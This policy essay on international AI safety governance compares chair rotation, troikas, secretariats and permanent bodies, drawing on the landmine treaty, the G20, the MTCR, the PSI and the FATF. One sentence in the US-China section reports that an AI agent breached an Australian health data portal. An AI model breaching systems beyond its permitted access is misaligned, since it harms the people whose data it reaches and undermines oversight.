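Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements a week later still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. When Trump and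 Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Trump's remarks support this view. He said AI had taken up little of his time with Xi, and that a country so far ahead does not want to share.

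Even a well-run channel between the United States and China would leave out other countries. VOA mentions an Australian government statement that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal in Australia. With only a bilateral channel, the United States might tell China about such an agent but have no agreed way to tell Australia. That is a good argument for a wider group, whether or not the two powers join it.

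### Landmines: a treaty without the largest military powers

The best-known case of smaller states going ahead without the great powers is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. In the 1990s these mines killed or injured thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. Governments met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen an older treaty on conventional weapons, but they decided by consensus, so states that wanted to keep their mines could block a ban. The conference agreed only on tighter limits.

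Canada then invited interested governments to Ottawa in October 1996. States chose whether to come as full participants, which meant supporting a ban, or as observers. Fifty came as full participants. On the last day, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. He had not warned most of them beforehand.

A core group of small and middle powers, including Canada, Austria, Belgium, Mexico, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, organised the process over the next fourteen months. Austria drafted the treaty text. Belgium hosted a conference in June where nearly a hundred states committed themselves to negotiating a ban, and Norway hosted the negotiations in September, with a South African as chair. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of civil society groups, worked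 closely with the core group and sat in the negotiations as an observer.

In Oslo a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay before the main obligations applied, and permission to keep the anti-personnel mines packaged with its anti-tank mines. The other states refused and adopted the treaty on 18 September without American support. In December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan did not.

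More than 160 states eventually joined, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's monitors recorded about 25 casualties a day from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about nine a day in 2013. Some of that decline came from the end of several wars and from clearance that donors would have paid for anyway.

The treaty also seems to have influenced some states that stayed out. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and China began voting for the yearly UN resolution supporting the treaty. In 2014 President Obama promised that the United States would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. But a government that has not joined can reverse such a policy without breaking a treaty obligation. Trump cancelled Obama's policy in 2020, Biden restored most of it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines to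 Ukraine. Russia has laid them there in very large numbers since its full-scale invasion.

That invasion also changed members' minds. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. Finland had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in and regretted Finland's decision. Finland and Norway therefore took opposite sides on the most famous agreement of this kind shortly before they launched the Call in 2026.

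### How much of the landmine case applies to AI?

An AI group could organize itself as the core group behind the ban did. A few governments volunteered to do the work, divided it among themselves, set a date and did not wait for the largest powers. The group also had members from Africa, Asia and Latin America from early on, which made it harder to dismiss the ban as a European or Canadian project.

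The result applies less well to AI. Dozens of states had mines in their own warehouses or fields, so members could save lives by destroying and clearing them, whatever the United States and Russia did. Most members of an AI group would have no frontier models, so a promise by Norway, Bahrain and Sierra Leone never to release a model that failed a safety test would change nothing.

The campaign also sought a ban, which anyone could understand, and photographs of injured children made governments ashamed to defend the weapon. AI safety commitments mostly concern degrees of risk and the quality of testing. It's difficult to stigmatise a company for weak evaluations, particularly when its model is popular.

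Mines were also of limited use to most of the states that gave them up, and five members left when mines came to matter again. Any AI commitment that puts members at a real disadvantage against outsiders could lose members in the same way. If France and Canada required six months of outside testing before release and American companies faced no such rule, Mistral AI and Cohere would lose customers, and the two governments would be under pressure to drop the requirement. Commitments to share information are safer, because a member gives up much less by keeping them when others do not. A group without the United States and China should probably start with information sharing and leave restraints that put members at a large disadvantage until at least one of those two countries is interested.

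### What leverage do middle powers have?

Supporters of a middle-power coalition believe it could influence companies as well as set an example, because companies want to sell in the EU, Japan and Canada. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology firms behave. Market access is the best-tested source of influence for such a coalition, but governments can also relax the conditions they attach to it. In 2026 the EU postponed its AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

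Purchasing works in a similar way without a new law. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea commit to buying from one another for hospitals, power grids, railways and other critical services. The proposal is meant to build up their industries, not to enforce safety promises, but the same governments could refuse to buy a model whose developer had published no test results. Their bargaining power depends on having another supplier that is good enough, and few companies make the most capable models.

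Testing capacity gives these states a different kind of influence. The UK AI Security Institute has skills that developers value, and Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister pointed to the expertise of Japan's own institute after the Paris meeting. An institute with access to a model can find a problem that the developer missed, and other governments will listen to the finding. But a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

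Europe, Japan and South Korea's strongest leverage, in theory, is their role in the supply chain. They make chip-making machines, memory and materials that the American industry cannot easily replace. Brookings advises them not to use this leverage, because it would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. Washington could respond by placing conditions on advanced chips and cloud services, or by imposing tariffs. Conditions on chips could affect Japan, for example, because its planned national computing cluster for industrial AI needs about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

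Sceptics think a coalition of middle powers would achieve very little. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development (BetaKit, *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*). Earlier that month, by contrast, a US export-control order had required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, and the company suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Five American technology companies also expect to spend more than $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, far more than any coalition of middle powers could spend.

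The adviser who doubted Canada's influence concluded that the country needed a coalition. Another speaker reported that many people at American AI companies wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate", because they didn't trust their own government on the subject. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked that same week for a US-led coalition. Middle powers are also divided. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica, and each government has a national champion or a security relationship to protect.

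The sceptics are right that no group of middle powers could make an American or Chinese developer abandon a model, and a group that claimed it could would soon look foolish. But following up on commitments mostly requires less power than that. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, so its nine governments can ask what each company has published and tell their own ministries and hospitals if it has published nothing. A company may care about that even if it does not fear a Canadian ban. The group has much less leverage over Google and Meta, which did not sign, and the least over Chinese developers whose models anyone can download and run.

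## Who should lead the group, and who should keep its records?

Someone has to write to companies such as Anthropic and Microsoft to ask what they have published, file the answers, and write again a year later. In a group without staff, the government holding the chair does this, and the files tend to stay in its ministry when another government takes over. But the chair doesn't have to keep the records. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which countries coordinate their controls on missile exports, changes its chair every year but keeps its records in Paris.

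### Four ways to lead

A fixed convener calls every meeting and drafts every paper for as long as it is willing. The work never has to be handed over, and the other members always know whom to contact. France could do this for the Paris Declaration. But the convener pays for most of the work, the other members may come to see the group as the convener's private project, and the group depends on one country's politics. President Macron has to leave office in May 2027, six months after the declaration, and the next president may not want to run a group on AI safety.

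Annual rotation, as in the G7, spreads the burden and means each member eventually learns how to run the group, but it also brings in a new team every year. If a new chair needs four months to learn the job and spends the last two preparing to leave, it has six months for the group's work. A two-year term with the same overhead would leave eighteen months. Rotation also predictably fails when the turn comes to a government that has no interest in the subject or no staff to assign to it.

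Co-chairs can split the costs, and a rich country can pair with a poorer one. In their memo on the AI summits, Velasco and colleagues give the example of the Seoul summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom organised together. They warn that co-chairs need more coordination and can reach a deadlock. Finland and Norway probably agree on enough to avoid this. The United States and Russia did not agree on enough, and the nuclear terrorism initiative they led together had to stop.

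In a troika, the past, present and next chairs work together. This takes little more than a regular call between three officials, and the next chair gets a year to learn. The chair still makes the decisions, so a troika cannot help much if one of the three refuses to talk to another. The EU uses a variant for its rotating Council presidency, in which three successive countries agree on a shared 18-month programme. All three leave together, whereas a G20-style troika replaces one member at a time.

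Even a rolling troika needs a written record to follow up promises beyond the next summit. If the AI summits had used a troika from the start, South Korea would have left it after the Paris summit. France, India and Switzerland would then have prepared the New Delhi summit without either of the governments that had organised the Seoul summit, where ministers promised to work on thresholds.

### How long would each member wait for its turn?

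If the sixteen participants that Velasco and colleagues suggested for a core group took one-year turns as chair, each would chair once every 16 years. With a troika of the next, present and past chairs, each would serve in it for three consecutive years and then spend 13 years outside it. In general, for *n* members and terms of *t* years, a full cycle takes *n* × *t* years, of which each member spends 3*t* in the troika and (*n* − 3) × *t* outside it. The table compares this with two-year terms and with a group of nine, the number of states that had signed the Paris Declaration by 10 November.

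| Members | Length of term | Each chairs once every | Consecutive years in the troika | Years outside it before returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 year | 16 years | 3 | 13 |
| 16 | 2 years | 32 years | 6 | 26 |
| 9 | 1 year | 9 years | 3 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 years | 18 years | 6 | 12 |

Rotating the chair keeps members involved only if the group is small. In a group of sixteen with annual terms, a government that chaired in 2027 would chair again in 2043. Diplomats usually change posts every three or four years, so hardly anyone who remembered the first term would still be in the job. With two-year terms, the next turn would come in 2059, which is too far away to influence how any government behaves now.

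Longer terms also mean fewer chairs. Over ten years, annual terms would let ten governments lead and require nine handovers between them, while two-year terms would let five lead and require four. For follow-up, having fewer handovers is probably more important than giving more governments a turn, because much of the work is asking the same question again and noticing when the answer has changed. The Somali piracy group moved to terms of at least two years as it matured.

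Staggered co-chairs would combine some of the advantages of rotation and longer terms. Each would serve two years, with one replaced every year, so one of the two would always have a year's experience. In a group of 16, each member would still get a turn every 16 years, and in a group of nine, every nine years. Governments could also be allowed to decline their turn. If only five of the nine wanted the job, each would serve two years out of every five, which is often enough for officials to remember how it works.

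### What the Oxford memo recommended, and what happened

Velasco and colleagues published their memo through the University of Oxford in January 2025, a month before the Paris summit. They wanted the core group to choose hosts two years ahead from competing bids, rotating between regions where possible. The past, present and next hosts would plan together. A committee of core members would keep a multi-year plan and set the agenda on advanced AI, while each host set the agenda for a second track on AI in the public interest. A small team would stay on from one summit to the next. Between the annual summits, ministers and experts would meet to review progress on earlier commitments.

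Several of the memo's thirty authors had a stake in the subject. Henry de Zoete advised the British prime minister on AI until July 2024 and was one of the United Kingdom's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit. Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart worked for Google DeepMind, and the memo proposes adding leading AI companies to the core track. Organisers of previous summits also took part in a workshop that informed the memo. These ties gave the authors inside knowledge of how summits work, but also some reason to judge the early ones kindly. They note that not every author agrees with every recommendation.

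Eighteen months later, governments had adopted little of the plan. In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues report that the series now has named hosts through 2028 but still relies on informal structures, agendas set by the host and an improvised secretariat. They think this limits its long-term influence on policy, and they again argue for a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings between summits. Naming hosts early is the easiest of these changes, because governments like hosting and nobody else has to give anything up.

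Parts of the original plan would also have worked badly. Only core members could bid to host, and the sixteen suggested members do not include Switzerland, the host for 2027. Regional rotation would have been uneven. If the summit alternated between the nine Western countries and the six from Asia and the Pacific, each Western country would host once every 18 years and each Asia-Pacific country once every 12. No country in Africa, Latin America or Eastern Europe would ever host.

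A more serious problem for follow-up is that hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". The committee could put the thresholds promised in Seoul on the agenda, and the host could still leave them out of the results. This concession may be necessary to get heads of government to attend, because a leader who pays for a summit wants some say over what it announces. A contact group does not need to stage a high-profile event, so its members could require every meeting to review the list of earlier promises and who is late in keeping them.

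### Host's staff, a small team or a full secretariat?

If the chair's officials do everything, the group needs no budget and can start immediately. But the quality of the records then depends on the habits of whichever ministry keeps them, and officials take what they know with them when they leave. Velasco and colleagues expect this arrangement to get harder as a group grows. A missing document can be sorted out by telephone among nine governments, but probably not among thirty.

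A small team that stays on when the chair changes solves most of this. It could start with three people, for example, one to keep the register of promises, one who understands model testing and one to organise meetings. Member governments could lend them and keep paying their salaries, so the group would need no treaty and little shared budget. Somebody still has to provide an office and replace people who leave. The arrangement breaks down if the government providing most of the staff loses interest, or if a new chair ignores the team and works through its own ministry. The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, which the British AI institute provides, has survived several changes of summit host, but it depends on British money.

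A full secretariat has its own staff, funding and rules, and no single chair controls it. It provides the best continuity, and its staff can ask awkward questions without appearing to speak for a rival government. It is also expensive and slow to negotiate. The choice of host organisation matters politically, too. Velasco and colleagues point out that China does not belong to the OECD, so it might not trust a secretariat there. They also note that international secretariats usually grow out of an existing organisation, which then arranges the summits. The AI summits began before they had a secretariat, which made them cheap to start but could complicate negotiations if governments later want permanent staff.

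For a group of nine to sixteen states, the small team looks like the best choice. Routine follow-up would not keep a large staff busy, but it is too much work for an official who is also preparing a leaders' meeting.

### What goes into a handover file

Velasco and colleagues wanted standard handover procedures within a year. *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, an article on the OECD's AI website from the weeks before the Paris summit, similarly calls for one central place to record discussions, decisions and action points, because the summits have no permanent host institution.

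The group would need to keep more than minutes. Suppose a new chair takes over follow-up on the whistleblower promise in the Paris Declaration. Six of the nine governments have answered the group's letter in writing. One has an extension until March because its parliament is debating a law. Another answered by telephone and asked the chair not to quote it, and the last has not replied since its responsible official retired. If the new chair receives only the minutes and the six letters, it will send the same stiff reminder to the other three governments. The first will be annoyed, the second will wonder who has heard about its call, and the third will never see the reminder because it will be addressed to the retired official.

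| What the file holds | What the new chair can do with it |
|---|---|
| The agreed text of each promise, in every official language, with dated lists of signatories | Settle arguments about wording and about who signed |
| The register, with the evidence for each status and the date of the last check | Ask about what has changed without starting again |
| Notes on what members agreed that unclear words mean, and where they disagreed | Apply the same standard as the last chair |
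| A name, a deputy and a telephone number for each member, checked within the past three months | Reach somebody who is responsible |
| Letters still waiting for an answer, extensions granted and dates in the next six months | Send the right reminder to the right government |
| A list of what members said in confidence, and who may see it | Avoid repeating it to the wrong people |
| Control of the website, mailing list and shared folders, with a second member able to restore them | Keep the records online and correct them |

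The outgoing chair can test the file before handing it over by giving it to an official who has never worked on the subject and asking for a draft of next month's letter to members. Whatever the official has to ask about is missing from the file. Three months before the term ends is a good time to do this, because the people who know the answers are still there.

At least two other members should hold complete copies, and the public papers should be kept somewhere no chair controls. Any UN member state can ask the Secretary-General to circulate a letter as an official document, so one letter would be enough to give a declaration and its list of signatories a permanent reference number. The IAEA's circulars do this for nuclear security pledges.

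### The G20's troika and a hostile chair

The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so each year's presidency runs the meetings and the official website. According to Dialogue Earth, a news organisation, the G20's troika of previous, current and next presidencies is meant to provide continuity across three years and carry unfinished business forward. For 2026 the three should have been South Africa, the United States and the United Kingdom, as the South African broadcaster eNCA (2025) reported when the presidency was about to change hands.

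The arrangement broke down almost immediately. According to African Insider, the United States told South Africa that it would abandon the troika and would not invite South Africa to any G20 meeting in 2026. South Africa sent the other members a diplomatic note asking them to object, arguing that the G20 can exclude a member only by consensus. When the US held its first meeting of sherpas on 15 and 16 December 2025, every member except South Africa attended, judging by the list in Asianet Newsable (2025). According to allAfrica's *South Africa Confirms Temporary Withdrawal From the G20*, South Africa then withdrew for the year and hoped to return under the British presidency in 2027.

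The United States also removed South Africa's 2025 documents from the official G20 website, including the leaders' declaration and its 30 pages of commitments, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Takes G20 Helm, Bars South Africa From First 2026 Meetings*. Copies survive elsewhere, for example in the University of Toronto's G20 archive, but officials could no longer find the previous year's commitments on the website where they would probably look first.

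A hostile government could do much less before it took the chair. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, but the other leaders still adopted a declaration. *The US G20 Presidency*, an analysis from the South African Institute of International Affairs, concludes that staying away does not give a state a veto, but that South Africa's exclusion raises questions about the troika as a source of continuity. A troika should work better when the chair is weak, since the past and next chairs can draft papers and remind the chair of deadlines. It offers very little protection against a chair that wants to break with its predecessor, because the past chair depends on the present one for its invitation.

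An AI contact group could reduce this risk with two written rules. The chair would have to invite every member to every meeting, and any three members could call a meeting if the chair had not called one for six months. These rules would not be legally binding, but they would give the other members an agreed procedure to follow when the chair misbehaves, which South Africa's partners lacked.

### Missile exports: a moving chair and a fixed address

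The G7 countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. They apply common guidelines to a common list of missile parts and technology, and each government decides on its own exports. The regime has no treaty and no secretariat. A different member takes the chair each year and usually hosts the annual plenary, the meeting of all members. France's foreign ministry is the permanent point of contact. It distributes the members' papers and hosts regular meetings of their diplomats in Paris. Technical experts meet separately to keep the list up to date.

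The papers therefore stay where they are when the chair changes. The most important record, the list, also exists in dozens of copies, because members write it into their own export laws. Under a weak chair, the regime may lose a year of talks with non-members or hold a badly prepared plenary, but diplomats still meet in Paris and customs officers still use the list.

The arrangement faced much worse conditions under Russia, which took the chair in October 2021 and invaded Ukraine four months later, with missiles among its main weapons. The regime survived, and Switzerland took over the chair in October 2022. Russia never controlled the group's paperwork, so it could not have withheld the files from Switzerland.

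Members decide by consensus, so Russia can block a change to the list whether or not it holds the chair. The fixed address preserves the group's records but doesn't help members reach decisions. It also makes the group depend on France, which would matter if France fell out with the other members. The model is attractive for AI because it costs so little. Norway, for example, could keep the register and the mailing list indefinitely while other governments took turns in the chair.

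### Interdicting weapons shipments: experts and hardly any chair

The Proliferation Security Initiative has even less structure. President George W. Bush announced it in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related materials, and officials often call it "an activity, not an organization". A state joins by endorsing a short statement of principles, and more than 100 have. An experts' group of about twenty states does most of the planning. Its military, police, customs and legal officials prepare exercises and discuss what went wrong in earlier ones. Members take turns hosting the meetings and exercises, so a weak host spoils only one event. A hostile host could do little more harm, because each state searches ships under its own laws, without needing a group vote.

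The arrangement that makes the initiative resilient also leaves it without a common public record. The US State Department publishes the list of participants, but each government holds the details of its own operations and keeps most of them secret. In October 2003, for example, American, British, German and Italian officials cooperated to divert the ship BBC China, which was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's nuclear programme. American leaders credited the initiative, while others involved said the operation had been separate. Outsiders therefore still cannot say how many shipments the initiative has stopped.

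The initiative also depends heavily on the United States, which started it and has done much of the organising. In his 2009 Prague speech, Obama said it should become a durable international institution, but it never acquired a secretariat. Its practical work continued, partly because navies and customs services train together anyway. AI institutes could run joint tests in the same way, with a different host each time. Joint exercises would not be enough for promises about whistleblowers or published findings, because somebody has to keep track of which states have kept them.

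### Does Geneva have a troika?

The next AI summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives overall coordination to Fabiola Gianotti, who headed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. According to the same document, the department for environment, transport, energy and communications leads the preparations with the foreign ministry and others. The foreign ministry has its own project lead, Ambassador Markus Reubi, as Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* reports.

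That is a solid team for organising an event. Gianotti's published tasks are to shape the summit's positioning, bring in prominent participants and encourage new initiatives, but not to check what happened to earlier ones. In August the government estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* (2026) later reported that 5.4 million had been set aside. Five per cent of the August estimate, or 300,000 francs, would probably pay one or two officials for a year to compile a register of promises from the first four summits and hand it to the next host.

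Switzerland is mainly inviting ministers rather than heads of government to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, according to the Swissinfo report *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. Members of all six parliamentary groups think this is too modest. They want more money, a focus on global risks and an explicit goal of producing results that others can check. Heads of government would bring more attention, but ministers may be better suited to a review, since they can spend an hour on who has done what.

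In November the Swiss government said it was willing to accept motions that would require it to work in Geneva for international minimum standards on extreme risks, and to support a network for shared safety standards and independent evaluation. cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* adds that the government gave no reasons and that the lower house still has to vote. The government may read the motions narrowly, because Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, had earlier promised that Switzerland would push for minimal international regulation.

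The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, but the Emirati and Swiss governments have described its role in the 2027 Geneva summit differently. *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, said the UAE would co-chair the Geneva summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, called it "a partner", according to Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The difference matters because a co-chair would have a say over the agenda, while a partner might only send observers. Neither the Federal Council's August announcement nor BAKOM's page mentions the UAE, which suggests that Switzerland sees itself as the only host.

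India, the previous host, has stayed involved. Switzerland worked closely with India to prepare its offer to host, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the two countries held a "Road to Geneva" meeting in Bengaluru, where participants discussed computing resources, data sharing and joint research (Business News This Week, *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*). These are sensible subjects for two governments interested in research, but they have little to do with what the New Delhi signatories promised.

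The past, present and next hosts all have some part in the preparations, but they do not yet form a troika. Switzerland has separate partnerships with India and the UAE, and the three governments have not announced joint meetings, a shared agenda or a common list of commitments to pass on. The two partnerships are probably enough for sharing knowledge about venues and guest lists, but the hosts could easily fail to pass on a commitment that none of them particularly likes.

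Turning this into a working troika would take very little work. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that Rösti has said Switzerland wants stable and effective processes for international dialogue. Gianotti's office could start a monthly call with one Indian and one Emirati official, ask the British, South Korean and French governments for their files from the first three summits, and reserve an hour in Geneva to discuss earlier promises. The thresholds would be an obvious first topic, since India, Switzerland and the UAE all signed the Seoul promise to work on them.

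## When does a group need a permanent body?

A contact group can ask every company that signed the Paris Declaration whether it can shut down a model during training, but it has no right to send anyone to check the answers. Better records and a better chair would not give it that right, which is one reason some governments, scientists and company heads want a permanent international body.

### What an informal group lacks

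Accascina (2026) points out in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. British and American institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should lack the same assurance. A contact group could ask the British institute for its findings, but it would see only what the institute and the developer agreed to share.

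A state breaks no rule if it does not report to an informal group, and a new government can drop its predecessor's promises without telling anyone. Finland had to give six months' notice before it left the landmine treaty, but it could leave a contact group without any notice.

A permanent body can lose members too, but it usually continues without them. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, the organisation lost its largest donor and had to cut staff. It kept its files and rules, and the remaining members still had to report disease outbreaks.

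### Who wants an international institution for AI?

The Call, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb also prefers a UN counterpart to the IAEA. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea only because of its link to the UN, DC News reported.

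Convening states, setting standards and verifying compliance require very different powers. Convening states requires a contact list and an agreed trigger for meeting, and Finland and Norway could arrange both this winter. Setting standards requires experts and a procedure for adopting what they write, so an informal group can at least produce drafts. Verification requires access to models, staff or computer logs, which only companies and their home governments can grant. The case for a permanent body therefore rests mostly on verification.

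Some of the people whose work a permanent body would check support the idea. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities, and Yoshua Bengio wanted a shared definition of an AI incident. Company heads have a commercial reason to favour common rules, since these would also bind their competitors, but their proposals may still be sincere.

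UN Secretary-General António Guterres has gone further than the Call. On 23 November, after a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

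The comparison with the IAEA has a serious weakness. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. Under the same rules for AI, Norway would have to accept inspections, while the United States and China could choose which sites to open. IAEA inspectors also check a state's records against uranium that they can weigh and measure. AI models would be harder to track this way because anyone with access to a model's files can copy them.

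Testing frontier models also costs money. The American government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An international body with the British institute's resources would therefore need about $80 million a year, or $5 million from each of sixteen members if they shared the cost equally. Many governments could afford that, but a three-person record-keeping team would cost far less.

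### The case against building one now

Negotiations are slow. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA came into being in July 1957. Its inspectors did not get comprehensive access to non-nuclear states until the 1970s. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Call, saying that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before, and that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing law (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*).

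One government can also stop the effort. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add verification. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials are just as sceptical of a body for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official said the government would press G20 members not to create new AI institutions. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

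Detailed rules also go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. As developers learn to train more capable models with the same computing power, a model below that threshold can match one that exceeded it a few years earlier. The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and treaty drafters could similarly put technical limits in an annex that experts revise.

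These objections are convincing against waiting for a new treaty organisation with inspectors. They apply much less to a small standing body that grows out of an existing group and takes on one task at a time. Governments have built such a body to deal with money laundering.

### The Financial Action Task Force: a temporary group that stayed

The G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in Paris in July 1989 because drug traffickers were moving their profits through ordinary banks. It had sixteen members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. In April 1990 it delivered forty recommendations, including that states should make money laundering a crime and that banks should identify their customers.

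The members could have disbanded the task force then, but they kept renewing its mandate for a few years at a time. They added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2019 their ministers made the mandate open-ended and lengthened the president's term from one year to two. The task force now has about forty members.

The FATF still has no treaty, and its recommendations are not legally binding. Its secretariat works at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, although the task force is not part of the OECD. The staff prepare meetings, keep records and help officials from different countries apply the same standard when they assess one another.

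These assessments, called mutual evaluations, began in the early 1990s. Officials from several governments read another country's laws, spend about two weeks interviewing its ministries, police and banks, and write a report with ratings. All the members debate the report before the task force publishes it. Many countries had passed the recommended laws and then hardly used them, so since 2014 the assessors have also rated results, such as whether prosecutors bring cases and courts convict anyone.

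In June 2000 the task force published a list of fifteen "non-cooperative" countries and territories, and added eight more in 2001. By October 2006 it had removed them all. Since 2010 it has kept two lists. The "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses by set dates, and the "black list" covers those against which the task force calls for extra checks or penalties. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for most of that time.

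### What gave the task force its power?

The Financial Action Task Force's lists put pressure on governments because banks around the world used them to decide which customers needed extra checks. The task force's evaluations supplied evidence, and its secretariat made them reasonably consistent, but a government could tolerate a bad report that had no financial consequences. The open-ended mandate did not create this pressure, because it came thirty years after the task force began and nineteen years after the first list.

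Julia Morse, a political scientist, found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime. She attributed much of the effect to pressure from banks and investors. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an IMF working paper, that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The exact number deserves some caution because the effect is very large and listed countries often have other economic problems. Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009) found no consistent damage from the earlier lists.

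In 2000 the task force also threatened to suspend Austria's membership because it allowed anonymous savings accounts. Austria changed its law within months.

But the FATF has had much more success in strengthening laws than in reducing crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. A permanent AI body could likewise get every government to adopt a good form for reporting incidents and still learn little about the most serious ones.

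### The states that were listed without a seat

None of the fifteen places on the 2000 list belonged to the task force. Many were small islands, including Dominica, Nauru and Niue, which had no part in writing the recommendations or deciding which places to list. Jason Sharman, a political scientist, argues that several small states adopted costly systems largely because they feared for their reputations, and that these systems did little for them.

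The task force's members had published a list of offenders, but they sometimes tolerated similar conduct at home. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. They found that firms in OECD countries were less likely to ask for proper identification than firms in tax havens.

The task force has answered part of the criticism. Nine regional bodies now carry out evaluations, so nearly every country can take part in one. In 2024 the task force's members also changed the grey-list criteria to focus on themselves, rich countries, and places with large financial sectors, and to list fewer of the poorest countries. But the members still make the final decision on listing.

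An AI group could copy the FATF's evaluations almost unchanged. Officials from Canada and Japan could spend a week in The Hague checking whether the Dutch whistleblower channel works, and then publish their findings. The FATF's lists would be much harder to copy because AI has no equivalent of the banks. Public hospitals, insurers and cloud companies could treat a developer differently after a bad report, but no common rule requires them to. The United States was also a founding member of the FATF, and its control over access to the dollar made foreign banks pay attention. An AI task force without the United States would lack that advantage. A list that named only countries with no frontier developers would also repeat the FATF's mistake of 2000.

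### The UN's Global Dialogue and its scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel that supplies it with evidence. The Dialogue lets all 193 member states discuss AI with companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in May 2027.

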